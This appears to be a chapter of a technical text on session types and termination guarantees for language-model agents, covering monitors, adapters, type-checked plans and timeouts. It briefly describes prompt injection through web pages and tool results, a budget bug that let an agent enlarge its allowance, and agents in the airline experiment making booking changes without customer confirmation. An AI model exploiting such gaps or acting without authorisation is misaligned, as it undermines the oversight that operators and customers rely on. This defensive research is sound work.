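### Linear logics with choice and failure

When a process in a linear system chooses one branch, it may also abandon the channels that the other branches were going to use. *Correctly Communicating Software* (2024) warns that carelessly discarding branches would break linearity.

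Caires and Pérez (2017), in *Linearity, Control Effects, and Behavioral Types*, avoid this problem by never discarding a branch. They add two types to classical linear logic, one for a session that may not take place and a dual one for a partner that can handle its absence. The process that might fail either signals `some` and continues, or signals `none`. On `none`, its partner drops the rest of its code and signals `none` on every other channel it holds, so no process is left waiting.

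A process may choose between P and Q only if all its channels allow for failure. In one example, a client either buys a film or watches the trailer. When this client interacts with the server, the system keeps both conversations and runs each to its end. Because it discards neither, the order of steps can't affect the result. Caires and Pérez also state that typed processes always terminate, and that the logical-relations method can prove this.

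A real agent has to commit to one alternative, because a harness can't both issue a refund and not issue it. Caires and Pérez's original system keeps both alternatives in "P or Q", and they compare it with one in which "P or Q" becomes either P or Q. They find that runs in the second system end in exactly the alternatives that the original system keeps, and that there are finitely many of these. So an agent that commits can't reach an outcome that the proof doesn't cover.

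Later versions build in commitment from the start. In *Typed Non-determinism in Functional and Concurrent Calculi* (van den Heuvel, Paulus and colleagues, 2022), processes commit gradually. For example, a customer called Eve might buy a film by card, buy it with cash, or watch the trailer. Once Eve sends `buy`, the trailer branch disappears, but both ways of paying remain open until the next message. The paper proves that typed processes keep their types and never deadlock, but a process's result now depends on which branch it takes. *Typed Non-determinism in Concurrent Calculi* (van den Heuvel, Nantes-Sobrinho and colleagues, 2024) uses immediate commitment instead, which is simpler, and still rules out deadlock.

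### Stopping with probability one

Without a limit on lookups, whether the agent stops depends on how it makes its choices. Suppose Undecided picks `done` with the same nonzero probability p every time. The chance that it makes at least k lookups is (1−p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the agent stops with probability one. This is called almost-sure termination. An infinite run is still possible, just as a fair coin could land heads forever.

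With p = 0.2, Undecided makes four lookups on average. It makes more than ten in 8.6% of runs, and replacing L with L_10 would force those runs to finish early.

Dal Lago and Padovani (2024), in *On the Almost-Sure Termination of Binary Sessions*, turn this kind of calculation into a type system. They start from the measures of Dagnino and Padovani, which bound the steps a process can still cause. In the new system, the measure can be any non-negative real number, and at a random choice the checker takes an average. If P has measure ℓ and Q has measure ℓ', then a process that continues as P with probability p, and otherwise as Q, has measure

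1 + pℓ + (1−p)ℓ'

Undecided's measure was 3 when the checker counted only the shorter branch. Its measure m now satisfies m = 1 + 2p + (1−p)(5 + m), where the 1 counts the choice itself, so m = 6/p − 3. For p = 0.2, m is 27, or an average of 22 messages and five choices.

Dal Lago and Padovani show that at each step the average measure falls by at least the probability that the process is still running. These probabilities add up to the expected number of steps, which therefore can't exceed the initial measure. So a typed process stops with probability one, after a finite expected number of steps, whatever order its parts run in. Their second type system has a weaker rule for choices and guarantees only that a process stops with probability one.

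We can read their main example as an agent that either finishes or delegates a subtask:

Delegate(x) = close x with probability p, otherwise νy.(Delegate(y) ∥ wait y; Delegate(x))

To delegate, the agent starts a helper of the same kind, waits for it to finish, and then faces the same choice again. The helper may start a helper of its own. Each choice lowers or raises the number of unfinished agents by one, and the run ends when that number reaches zero.

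Closing costs 1 and waiting is free. The delegating branch contains two copies of Delegate, so it costs 2ℓ:

ℓ = 1 + p + (1−p)·2ℓ

ℓ = (1+p)/(2p−1)

This has a positive solution only if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.6 the bound is 8 steps, made up of an average of five choices and three closing signals.

The chance q that the whole system stops satisfies a different equation. Either the agent finishes at once, or it delegates and then both the helper and the agent have to stop:

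q = p + (1−p)q²

The solutions are 1 and p/(1−p), and the chance of stopping is the smaller of the two. This is because the chance of stopping within a given depth of delegation starts at zero and rises as we allow more depth, but never passes the smaller solution.

| p | Chance of stopping | Bound on the expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 75.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | none, because the expected number is infinite |
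| 0.4 | 2/3 | none, because a third of runs never end |

At p = 0.5, half of all runs end at the first choice, but about one in 40 makes more than 1,000 choices, and about one in 1,250 makes more than a million. If each choice is a model call that costs one cent, a run of a million choices costs $10,000. These rare long runs make the average number of choices infinite, even though every run stops with probability one.

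At p = 0.4, every unfinished agent has a 40% chance of finishing at its next choice, so an end is always reachable and Delegate is fairly terminating. Dal Lago and Padovani use the same process, with an open choice in place of the coin, to show that fair termination can be too weak.

### Types with probabilities in them

Delegation is risky because it creates more work. A loop that only repeats is safer if it has the same non-zero chance of exiting in every round. Heijltjes (2026), in *Probabilistic Simple Types for Almost-Sure Termination*, bases a type system on this fact. The type of the loop's body records the probability of each outcome. For example, the body might return heads with probability 1/2, return tails with probability 1/4, and otherwise repeat. The checker removes the repeating outcome and rescales the others, so the loop returns heads with probability 2/3 and tails with probability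 1/3. If the probabilities in a complete program's type add up to one, the program stops almost surely.

The average running time can still be infinite. In one of Heijltjes's examples, a program tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run a task or double it and toss again. It runs 2^n copies of the original task with probability 1/2^(n+1), so each value of n adds half a copy to the average. An agent that can expand its plan repeatedly before carrying it out could have this problem, even if it rarely expands the plan more than a few times.

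*Probabilistic Resource-Aware Session Types* (Das, Wang and Hoffmann, 2020) adds probabilities to session types in an extension of Rast. A type can specify that a provider sends one label with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. The checker verifies these probabilities from coin tosses in the program, or from labels that arrive on other channels with known probabilities. It can also infer bounds on expected resource use, such as the average number of messages. The coin-toss probabilities must be constants.

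Such types also let one calculate the probability that a session ends successfully. In *Probabilistic Analysis of Binary Sessions*, Inverso, Melgratti and colleagues (2020) mark some endings of a protocol as successful. In their auction, the seller accepts each bid with probability 1/4 and otherwise makes a counteroffer. The buyer then quits with probability 2/3 and otherwise bids again. The buyer's chance of winning satisfies s = 1/4 + (3/4)(1/3)s, so s is 1/3. A lookup protocol could likewise mark "found the hours" as successful and "gave up" as unsuccessful.

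Inverso and colleagues require every state of the protocol to have some path to an end, which is almost the condition for fair termination. In their setting this guarantees almost-sure termination, because their protocols have finitely many states and fixed probabilities. From any state, the session therefore has at least some fixed positive chance of ending within a fixed number of steps, and it gets that chance repeatedly until it ends. This argument doesn't apply to Delegate at p = 0.4, because its number of unfinished agents can grow without limit.

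### Why a learned agent has no fixed stopping chance

A developer could connect a language model to one of these type checkers by declaring that the model sends `done` with probability 0.2. The checker would derive an expected cost from that probability, but it couldn't verify the probability itself. For most agents, no single probability is correct.

The chance that an agent stops depends on the conversation so far. An agent that has just found the museum's hours will probably stop, while one that has received the same wrong page six times may be more likely to reword its query than it was at the start. The chance also depends on the task, because some questions have no answer online, and on the model. In the robotics benchmark mentioned earlier, limits ended far more episodes for some models than for others, so upgrading the model can make an earlier estimate of that chance useless.

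Even if none of this changed during a run, the average chance of stopping could be misleading. Suppose that on 95% of tasks an agent stops with probability 1/2 after each result, and on the other 5% it never stops. Over all tasks, it stops after the first result 47.5% of the time. About one run in 20 would still be going after 20 results, whereas a fixed 47.5% chance of stopping after each result would leave only about one in 400,000.

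Other people's text also affects the agent's chance of stopping, since search results go into the prompt. A page might say that its opening hours are out of date and that visitors should search again for the current ones. Whether its author meant well or wanted to run up the agent's bill, an outsider then has partial control over whether the agent stops. The text of a web page can't change the odds of a coin flip in the agent's own code.

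A language model agent must stop almost surely if the harness trims the history to a fixed length, so that only finitely many prompts exist, and the model gives every possible reply a non-zero probability. The probability of a final answer then has a smallest value above zero across all prompts, and the agent has at least that chance of stopping in every round. But many systems discard unlikely words before sampling or always choose the likeliest one, which makes some probabilities exactly zero. Even when both conditions hold, if the smallest chance is one in a billion, runs could average as many as a billion rounds.

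### An exit that is always possible and often unused

Without a smallest chance, the argument fails even for a single agent that never delegates. Suppose Undecided becomes more stubborn as it goes on, and stops in round n with probability 1/(n+1)². It stops with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second and 1/16 in the third. The chance that it is still running after N rounds is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(N+1)²) = (N+2)/(2(N+1))

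The right-hand side follows from writing each factor 1 − 1/(n+1)² as n(n+2)/(n+1)², because nearly everything in the product then cancels. The result is 3/4 for N = 1 and 12/22, or about 55%, for N = 10. As N grows, it approaches 1/2, so half of all runs never end, even though the agent could have stopped in every round. An agent that is still going after ten rounds has a one-in-twelve chance of ever stopping.

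An agent can stop almost surely even if its chance of stopping shrinks every round. For example, if an agent that reaches round n stops there with probability 1/(n+1), the chance that it is still running after N rounds is 1/(N+1), which goes to zero. This agent stops almost surely, though its expected number of rounds is infinite. In general, if the chance of stopping is below one in every round, the agent has a positive probability of running forever exactly when those chances have a finite sum.

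Heijltjes gives a more extreme case, in which the exit chance starts at p and is squared each round. If p is 1/2, about 35% of runs never end. The type checker rejects this loop because its input and output must have the same type, and "exits with probability q" and "exits with probability q²" are different types. For the same reason, it rejects loops whose exit chance rises, which are harmless.

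A checker for fair termination accepts the stubborn agent because its code is the same as Undecided's. Ciccone, Dagnino and Padovani, in *Fair termination of multiparty sessions*, describe fairness as disregarding interactions "deemed unfair and therefore unrealistic". Yet half of the stubborn agent's runs are unfair. Unfair runs are unrealistic in a finite system with fixed probabilities, where they have probability zero, but we have no reason to assume the same of a learned agent.

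Fairness is much easier to justify for a scheduler than for a model's choices. *Verifying Almost Sure Termination for Randomized Distributed Algorithms* (2026) proves that several protocols for reaching agreement among computers stop almost surely under weak fairness, which means that a process that stays ready to act eventually gets its turn. A scheduler can ensure this by giving each process a turn in order, but it can't make a model more likely to choose `done`.

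Junge, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types*, separate the two kinds of fairness. They use types that keep the probabilities of coin tosses but assign none to decisions that depend on data. They compute the lowest probability of a good outcome across all ways of making those decisions, assuming fairness only about which participants get to act. One of their examples avoids deadlock with probability at least 9/14, whatever those decisions are.

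A model's decision to search again surely depends on data. If we treat it this way, the worst case for L is an agent that always picks `call`, so the guaranteed chance of finishing is zero. For L_10, the worst case is an agent that makes ten lookups and then finishes.

A developer who wants a fixed exit probability can have the harness end the session at random. If the harness does this with probability 0.02 after each result, regardless of the model's output, the agent makes at most 50 lookups on average. But a counter can limit every session to 50 lookups, so there is little reason to prefer random stopping.

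### What measurement can support

A tester can still measure how often an agent stops. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 tasks at random from the queries users sent last month, and the agent finishes all of them within 20 turns. The tester can then be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of such tasks would take longer, because if the true share were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no long run among 1,000 would be about 5%. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs, all finishing within 20 turns.

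The result concerns finishing within 20 turns, because nobody can observe that a run never ends. Extrapolating beyond that limit is risky. If a tester stops the stubborn agent's runs after ten rounds, about 45% will already have ended. Fitting a constant stopping rate to the data gives about 7% per round. The tester would then predict that every run eventually ends, after 14 rounds on average, although half never do.

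Without the cap, testing the agent by simulation may never finish. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (Bouyer and Haddad, 2024) proves that simulating a random system finishes with probability one exactly when the system is decisive. In a decisive system, a run will, with probability one, reach either its goal or a state from which the goal is impossible. The stubborn agent isn't decisive, because its goal always stays possible but it has an even chance of never getting there. A tester who waits for each run to end therefore has an even chance of waiting forever on the first run.

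When an agent can delegate, a small error in estimating p, the probability that it finishes instead, can greatly change the bound on the number of steps. If an agent finished instead of delegating in 220 of 400 decisions, and we assume the decisions were independent, our best estimate of p is 0.55 and Dal Lago and Padovani's formula gives a bound of 15.5 steps. But the 95% confidence interval for p runs from just above 0.50 to just below 0.60, so the bound could be anywhere from about 8 steps to several hundred. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because an agent and its helpers use the same model and often work on the same confusing material.

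A useful test report would therefore state the model version, the sampling settings, the harness, the tools and the source of the tasks. If any of these changes, someone has to repeat the test. Random sampling also gives little evidence about attacks, because attackers choose their text for its unusual effect.

A typed proof could use the measured stopping rate as an assumption. If an agent stops with probability at least ε in every round, whatever has happened before, then it takes at most 1/ε rounds on average. But this assumption must hold for every possible history, and the measured rate is only an average over the histories that came up in testing. No number of ordinary runs can establish the assumption for a history that none of them reached.

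The type checker's result for L_10 follows from the code and the typing rules, so it covers every result a search tool could return, including one written by an attacker, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. The 0.3% limit, by contrast, is an inference from a sample, and the method used can give a wrong limit in up to 5% of tests. For an agent that follows L_10, the tester can rely on the type checker for termination and measure how often the agent uses up its ten lookups without finding the museum's hours.

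## Can a language model, which cannot be type-checked, be held to the protocol?

The harness Ask relied on the model sending either `call` or `done`, but a real model can write anything. When the harness is waiting for the next step in a search, the model might name a tool that doesn't exist, leave out the query, or write a paragraph about how museums set their opening hours. No type checker can rule this out, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, which the typing rules don't cover.

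Developers can still put checkable code around the model. A monitor inspects each message and blocks the illegal ones. An adapter turns whatever the model writes into a legal message. Alternatively, the model can write its whole plan as a program, which the type checker examines before anything runs. An adapter or a checked plan can bring a conversation to its proper end, while a monitor can stop it early but cannot complete it.

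### A monitor that blocks illegal messages

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues generate monitors automatically from session types. The monitor sits on the channel between the agent and the tool, and every message has to pass through it. It treats the agent as a black box, which means that it sees the messages but not the code. It follows the type step by step:

- Where the type lets the agent choose, the monitor waits for a message from the agent. If the label and the contents are legal, it forwards the message to the tool. Otherwise it flags a violation by the agent and shuts down.
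- Where the agent should receive something, the monitor waits for the tool's message, checks it in the same way, and either forwards it or flags a violation by the tool.
- Where the type repeats, the monitor does too.

These monitors are sound, so if the monitor for a type S flags an agent, the agent doesn't have type S. The monitor therefore never flags an agent that has type S, even one that never finishes. Forever has type L, for example, so the monitor for L never flags it, however long it keeps searching. The monitor *llmcontract*, which builds on this theory, comes with an example that exchanges `Ping` and `Pong` a hundred times. The monitor approves every message and could do so indefinitely, because the protocol has no end.

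A complete monitor would flag every agent that lacks the type. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove something weaker. Suppose an agent lacks type S and contains no dead code. (An illegal message in code that never runs would fail the type check without doing any harm.) Then at least one run of the monitored agent gets stuck, and the tool isn't at fault. But the monitor flags the agent only if it sends a wrong label or wrong contents. In the other cases it just waits. For example, the agent may have:

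- stopped without sending `done`
- started waiting for a result it never asked for
- crashed while working out its next query.

Some of these are easy to catch with extra equipment. For instance, a signal that the agent has exited would show that it left early. It's harder to detect when the agent and the monitor are both waiting for a message. A timeout can't prove that this has happened, because a slow agent that follows the protocol would trigger it too.

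A better monitor can't close the gap. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove that no black-box monitor is both sound and complete for any protocol except `end`. In the lookup protocol, where the agent moves first, an agent that does nothing lacks type L because it never sends a label, so a complete monitor must flag it. The monitor must do this without receiving a message, so it can also flag a correct agent that was about to send `call`, which makes it unsound.

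Monitoring the tool has a similar problem. A monitor of this kind can't distinguish a correct tool from one that handles `call` but not `done`. The two behave identically until they receive `done`, so if the monitor flags the faulty tool before any message passes or after a `call`, it can flag the correct one too. A `done` would separate them, but the monitor can't observe that a tool has refused a message.

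Monitoring does not guarantee that a session finishes. Suppose Forever runs under a monitor for L_10. The monitor lets ten lookups through, then flags the eleventh `call`, and everything stops. This usefully limits the traffic, but the tool never receives `done`, so it keeps waiting and its session never reaches `end`. An agent that stops sending messages after its third lookup also leaves the tool waiting, without breaking any rule that the monitor can check.

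These limits have long been known. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor that can only cut a run short can enforce exactly the safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows up at a definite point in the run. "At most ten lookups" is a safety property, but "the agent eventually sends `done`" isn't, because an agent that hasn't sent it yet may still do so. Monitors that can also suppress and insert messages can enforce strictly more properties. So ending the session properly requires code that can send `done` on the model's behalf.

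### An adapter that always has a legal move

An adapter holds the channel x and queries the model through an ordinary function call. The model has no access to x, so it can't drop x, copy it or send anything on it.

Here is an adapter for L_n. `ask(h)` sends the model the conversation so far, h, with a description of the legal moves, and returns the model's reply. `parse` classifies the reply as a legal query, a request to stop, or unusable. Because queries now have to carry text, we add two instructions. x!q sends the text q on x, and x?r receives a text on x and names it r. The adapter also tracks n, the number of lookups left, and k, the number of tries left for the current move. Each new move starts with K tries.

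Adapt(0, k, h) = x.done; close x

Adapt(n+1, 0, h) = x.done; close x

Adapt(n+1, k+1, h) = case parse(ask(h)) {query q ⇒ x.call; x!q; x?r; Adapt(n, K, h+q+r), stop ⇒ x.done; close x, unusable ⇒ Adapt(n+1, k, h+error)}

If the model asks for the museum's hours, the adapter sends `call` and the query, waits for the result, and starts again with one fewer lookup left. If the model writes an essay instead, the adapter adds an error message to the conversation and prompts the model again. After K failures in a row, the adapter takes the default exit and sends `done`.

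Provided that `ask` and `parse` always return, Adapt(n, k, h) provides L_n on x, whatever n, k and h are. The proof is by induction:

1. With no lookups left, the adapter sends `done`, the only label in L_0, and closes.
2. With no tries left, it also sends `done`, which every L_n allows.
3. Otherwise, all three branches have to provide L_(n+1). The query branch sends `call` and a query and receives a result, as L_(n+1) requires. It then has to provide L_n, which we may assume because fewer lookups remain. The stop branch is like step 2. The unusable branch hasn't sent anything yet, so it still has to provide L_(n+1), which we may assume because fewer tries remain.

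Every recursive call either lowers n, or keeps n and lowers k, so the argument isn't circular. For fixed n and K, one could also expand the adapter into a finite program without recursion, the kind the termination theorem covers. With ten lookups and three tries, the expanded program contains 88,572 copies of the model call, but no run makes more than 30 calls. The adapter always terminates when connected to a tool that has passed the type check, no matter what the model writes.

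With an adapter, the model becomes a local computation that only has to return, which is a much weaker requirement than passing the type checker. A model call can still hang, so the adapter needs a timeout.

The type guarantees a legal exit but not a sensible one. Consider a protocol in which the customer has paid and the agent must now send `book` or `refund`. If the model's replies are all unusable, the adapter has to choose between `book` and `refund` itself, and the checker accepts either. The designer can avoid this by including an exit label wherever the agent has a choice. A separate label such as `gave_up` would also distinguish a run with only unusable replies from a successful one.

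*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern for model calls in general. Its guard calls the model up to K times and checks each output against a contract. When an output fails, the guard sends the model the parts of the contract that the output broke. If all K attempts fail, it runs a fallback program that a verifier has already proved to satisfy the contract.

In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, the model is asked to add annotations to a program without changing anything else. The fallback returns the program with no annotations, which satisfies the contract but achieves nothing. They therefore also train the model to meet its contracts, so that the guard uses the fallback less often.

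An adapter wastes fewer tries if the model can't easily make an illegal move. In an example from *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a schema restricts the model's reply to the actions available in the current state, and a separate monitor allows or blocks the chosen action. The example has only four runs with a small model, so it shows how the schema and monitor work together but not how often they help. The termination proof doesn't depend on such restrictions, because `parse` rejects illegal moves anyway.

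### Concordat

Sikaroudi's library Concordat restricts the model by hiding tools. The developer writes the agent as a Python class in which each tool is a method. A note on each method gives the state in which the agent may use the tool and the state it leads to. For example, a refund agent can at first only check the customer's identity. If the check succeeds, it can propose a refund and request a decision, but only a person can approve or reject the proposal.

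On each turn, Concordat shows the model only the tools that are legal at that point. If the model calls a different tool or gives invalid arguments, it receives an error and the tool doesn't run. In the first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then explained the changing list in the prompt and added the currently allowed actions to the end of each tool result.

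Concordat checks five conditions when a developer defines a protocol:

1. There is at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no actions.
3. Every allowed action leads to some state.
4. Every state is reachable from the start.
5. Every state can reach a final state.

A protocol can meet the fifth condition and still permit endless loops, as L does. In Sikaroudi's airline experiment, for example, the agent can always end the session by transferring the customer to a human, but it can also look up flights forever. Concordat also has no default exit like the adapter's, so a model that keeps calling hidden tools keeps getting errors.

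The budget stops these runs, cutting them short when it runs out. The refund agent, for instance, may use 50,000 tokens and ten tool calls, and an agent that hands work to another agent has to give it part of its own allowance. This works only if the allowances can't grow. In version 0.0.3 of Concordat, an agent could increase its budget by handing over a negative amount. Version 0.0.4 fixed this.

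Developers can also extend an existing agent. Concordat rejects an extension that skips a required step, such as one that issues a refund without approval. But an extension may add steps between the original ones, and these can form a loop, so the extended agent keeps the original order of steps but not the limit on how many it can take. For example, the refund agent takes at most three steps, but an extended version could have a search tool that it may use any number of times.

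### The airline experiment

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline requires a "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking, and a protocol with two states encodes this policy. In one state, the agent can chat and look things up. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves it to the other state, where it can also use the tools that change bookings. Any other customer message returns it to lookups only.

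The benchmark's customers normally confirm a change without objecting, so Sikaroudi instructed them to object the first time the agent asked for confirmation and to agree only if it asked again. The comparison was the benchmark's standard agent, which had the same policy in its prompt but could use every tool at any time.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
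| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The standard agent broke the rule in about a quarter of its runs with either model. It never broke the rule when the customers were cooperative. The differences in tasks passed aren't statistically significant for either model.

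With Haiku, the standard agent passed 13 runs that the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Before the GPT-4.1 runs, Sikaroudi added instructions that pushback is neither a confirmation nor a reason to transfer the customer, and that the agent should keep asking as long as the customer wants the change. This works for customers who agree the second time, but a customer who never says yes could now keep the conversation going until a budget or turn limit ends it.

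As Sikaroudi points out, the Concordat agent could only have scored zero in the table, because the experiment recognises a "yes" with the same test that unlocks the tools. The real evidence is how often the standard agent broke the rule and how little, if at all, enforcing it reduced the number of tasks passed. Sikaroudi read the customer messages that preceded 49 of the flagged changes, and 47 clearly contained no confirmation.

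The test for "yes" is also crude enough to accept "yes, but not that one", and Sikaroudi recommends a button for real use. The study covers one domain and two models with few trials, and API limits interrupted some of the runs. Real customers may also push in other ways. The study introduced the new instructions and a new model together, so we can't tell whether the instructions helped. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, completed only 20 tasks, all with cooperative customers.

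### Rules about the order of tool calls

Other systems enforce individual rules instead of a whole protocol. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". When the model proposes a tool call, a logic solver checks whether the run could still obey the rules after that call. If not, the model has to try again. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on τ-bench, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 77.4% to 100% and task success from 71.8% to 75.2%.

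After a fixed number of failed tries, Agent-C issues a harmless call that records an error, and the run continues. The limit applies to each step separately, so a model that never manages a legal call could go on producing errors forever. The main theorem of Kamath and colleagues covers only runs that end properly. Agent-C can also require an agent to close every file it opens, but an agent that never closes a file passes the check at every step, because it could still close the file later. Concordat's fifth condition has the same gap.

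*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) treats such duties more explicitly. Its system, ContrAgent, compiles each rule into a small automaton that checks tool calls without consulting a model. It enforces a rule like "at most two transfers" by blocking the third. A rule like "send a confirmation after each refund" stays pending until the agent complies. If the agent ignores a reminder about a pending rule, ContrAgent records a failure. But it sends the reminder when the session ends, so an agent whose session never ends doesn't receive one.

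Blocking individual calls can leave an agent almost as useful as before. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service procedures, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. ContrAgent blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, compared with 32% for the model alone, while success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%. Using a second language model as a guard also blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, but success on permitted tasks fell to 24%.

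### Checking a whole plan before it runs

All these systems check one move at a time. A model can also commit to its moves in advance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from 2026, distinguishes plans in the form of step-by-step traces, graphs and code, and a plan in code is open to program analysis before it runs. For the museum's hours, the model might write this:

Plan = x.call; x!"museum opening hours Sunday"; x?r; if r contains "Sunday" then (x.done; close x) else (x.call; x!"museum visitor information"; x?s; x.done; close x)

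The plan has type L_2, since it makes at most two lookups and sends `done` on both paths. The termination theorem applies to it because the proof doesn't depend on who wrote the program. The model makes no choices while the plan runs, so the proof doesn't have to assume that model calls return. If the model writes Forever instead, the checker rejects it for every L_n and nothing runs.

The disadvantage is that the plan has to specify in advance how to handle the results. It can test whether a page contains the word "Sunday", but not whether the page is about a museum in another city. The plan has to call a model for such judgements while it runs, and each of these calls needs an adapter.

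SEVerA combines the two. A planner model writes an agent as a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and every model call inside the program must go through a guard. The verifier then proves that the program meets its specification whatever the guarded models return, so later training of these models can't invalidate the proof. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the resulting agents passed 52.6% of airline tasks in a newer version of τ-bench, with no violations. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the library functions a program uses are correct and always terminate.

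The theorem covers the finished plan but not the process of writing it. If the checker rejects a plan, the harness sends the errors back to the model, which tries again but may never write an acceptable one. The LiteRAG planner kept prompting its model until a plan parsed, with no limit on attempts. SEVerA lets the user cap the number of attempts and, when it reaches the cap, returns the best verified program so far.

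A lookup harness could also use a cap and fall back on the plan `x.done; close x`, which has type L_n for every n. This works like the adapter, but with whole plans instead of single moves.

The harness must also run the program the checker accepted. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a setup where one model writes a plan and passes it to a general-purpose agent, but nothing forces the agent to follow it. Type-checking such a plan proves nothing about what the agent will do.

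Tomkins-Flanagan, Hanley and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did It Again!*, try to bring the types closer to the network itself. Their language, Doug, uses types from a relative of linear logic. Every typed program in Doug halts in polynomial time, partly because recursive calls use up tokens called credits.

Doug represents each type as a vector, with similar types close together. A neural network could then learn to predict what type of program a task needs, narrowing the search for a program. Tomkins-Flanagan and colleagues haven't yet shown that a network can learn this, or that it would save time overall. Even if it works, the guarantee would apply to the programs the network writes and not to the network, and Doug's types don't describe conversations.

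### Traffic outside the channel

A monitor, an adapter and a checked plan control only what passes through their own channels. Suppose an agent follows L_10, but its tool runs commands on a computer instead of searching the web. One legal call could start a script that searches in an endless loop. The channel carries one call and one result, and the session ends properly while the script keeps running.

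An agent's written answers can also escape the check. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in an agent's tool results. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, while others took effect in its reply.

A monitor outside the channel also depends on what the harness reports to it. In an example loop from llmcontract's documentation, the harness runs each tool and then reports the result to the monitor. If the model's reply contains two tool calls, the second tool has already run by the time the monitor flags the call. An adapter avoids this problem if every call to the tool has to go through it, which means the agent can't have another route, such as a command line with access to the same password.

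## What happens when a tool or the model does not answer?

A legal call on the right channel can still get no answer. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for running code that got stuck and never returned. The request stayed open and blocked the rest of the interaction.

The termination theorem doesn't help here, because it assumes that every local computation returns. A type checker will accept a tool that receives a query and is written to send a result after its search finishes, even if the search is endless. Once the tool hangs, no more messages pass, so the system has terminated in the strict sense even though the tool never sent its result.

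A monitor that only checks the order of messages doesn't help either, because a message that never comes breaks no rule about order. If the monitor has seen `call` and a query and then waited forty minutes, its record is the same as that of a session in which the result arrives a minute later. This is true however long it waits, so a finite record can't show that a tool will never answer. It can show that the tool didn't answer within 30 seconds, if someone has set that limit and is timing the call.

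### Giving silence a label

A timeout turns the missing message into an event, and the protocol can then have a branch for it. Here is the bounded lookup protocol with room for failure:

T_0 = ⊕{done: 1}

T_(n+1) = ⊕{call: Query ⊗ &{result: Result ⊸ T_n, error: Result ⊸ T_n, timeout: T_n}, done: 1}

After each query, the agent waits for one of three labels. The `error` label comes with text explaining the problem, and `timeout` comes with nothing.

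A silent tool can't send `timeout`, so the harness has to. It can run a gateway, a small process between the agent and the remote tool:

Gate_0 = case x {done ⇒ wait x; close z}

Gate_(n+1) = case x {call ⇒ x?q; case fetch(q) {answer r ⇒ x.result; x!r; Gate_n, failure e ⇒ x.error; x!e; Gate_n, nothing ⇒ x.timeout; Gate_n}, done ⇒ wait x; close z}

The function `fetch` sends the query to the remote tool and returns within 30 seconds, with or without an answer. The adapter handles the model in the same way. The remote tool has no access to x, so it doesn't need type-checking. The theorem covers the agent and the gateway as long as `fetch` returns, which depends on the harness's own computer and clock.

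The agent now needs code for all three labels, and the checker rejects an agent that handles only `result`. In the adapter, the branch for a legal query becomes

query q ⇒ x.call; x!q; case x {result ⇒ x?r; Adapt(n, K, h+q+r), error ⇒ x?e; Adapt(n, K, h+q+e), timeout ⇒ Adapt(n, K, h+q+"no answer")}

The model then receives notice that the search timed out and can try another query or stop. Each timeout uses up a lookup. If the protocol gave the lookup back, T_(n+1) would have to refer to itself, and the agent could keep retrying a dead tool forever. An answered lookup takes four messages and a timeout takes three, so no run under T_10 exceeds 42 messages.

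The protocol doesn't need a new label for when the model doesn't answer, because the model isn't a party to x. The adapter can set a deadline for `ask(h)` and treat a missed deadline as an unusable reply.

Choosing the deadline involves some guesswork. In one of Owotogbe and colleagues' examples, a browser-automation project's fixed 15-second limit cut off a text-entry step that needed longer.

Answers can also arrive after the deadline. Suppose the search for a museum's hours times out, the agent asks for the museum's address instead, and then the hours arrive. A gateway that forwarded the next message it received would present the hours as the address. The gateway therefore has to number its requests and discard answers to the ones it has abandoned.

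In T_n, the gateway alone chooses between `result` and `timeout`. Letting the agent send `cancel` at any point while it waits would be more natural, but then the agent could cancel just as the tool was sending its result. A point where either party may move first is called a mixed choice, and the types used so far don't have one. *Mixed Choice in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* (2026) notes that aspects of mixed choice arise naturally in failure handling.

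### Cancelling a channel

A `timeout` label helps only where the protocol's designer put one. Three typed languages let a party abandon a session anywhere, or almost anywhere, without leaving its partner waiting.

The first relaxes linear channels to affine ones. Simply dropping a channel would leave the other party stuck, so Mostrous and Vasconcelos (2018), in *Affine Sessions*, add an explicit action that cancels it. In their bookshop example, a buyer who has picked `buy` by accident can cancel, although the protocol has no label for changing one's mind. What happens next depends on what the other party was about to do:

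- If it sends something, the message disappears, and the cancellation spreads to any channel inside the message.
- If it tries to receive something, it gets a substitute channel with a cancelled partner.
- If it waits for a label, it continues in the branch that comes last in a fixed order.

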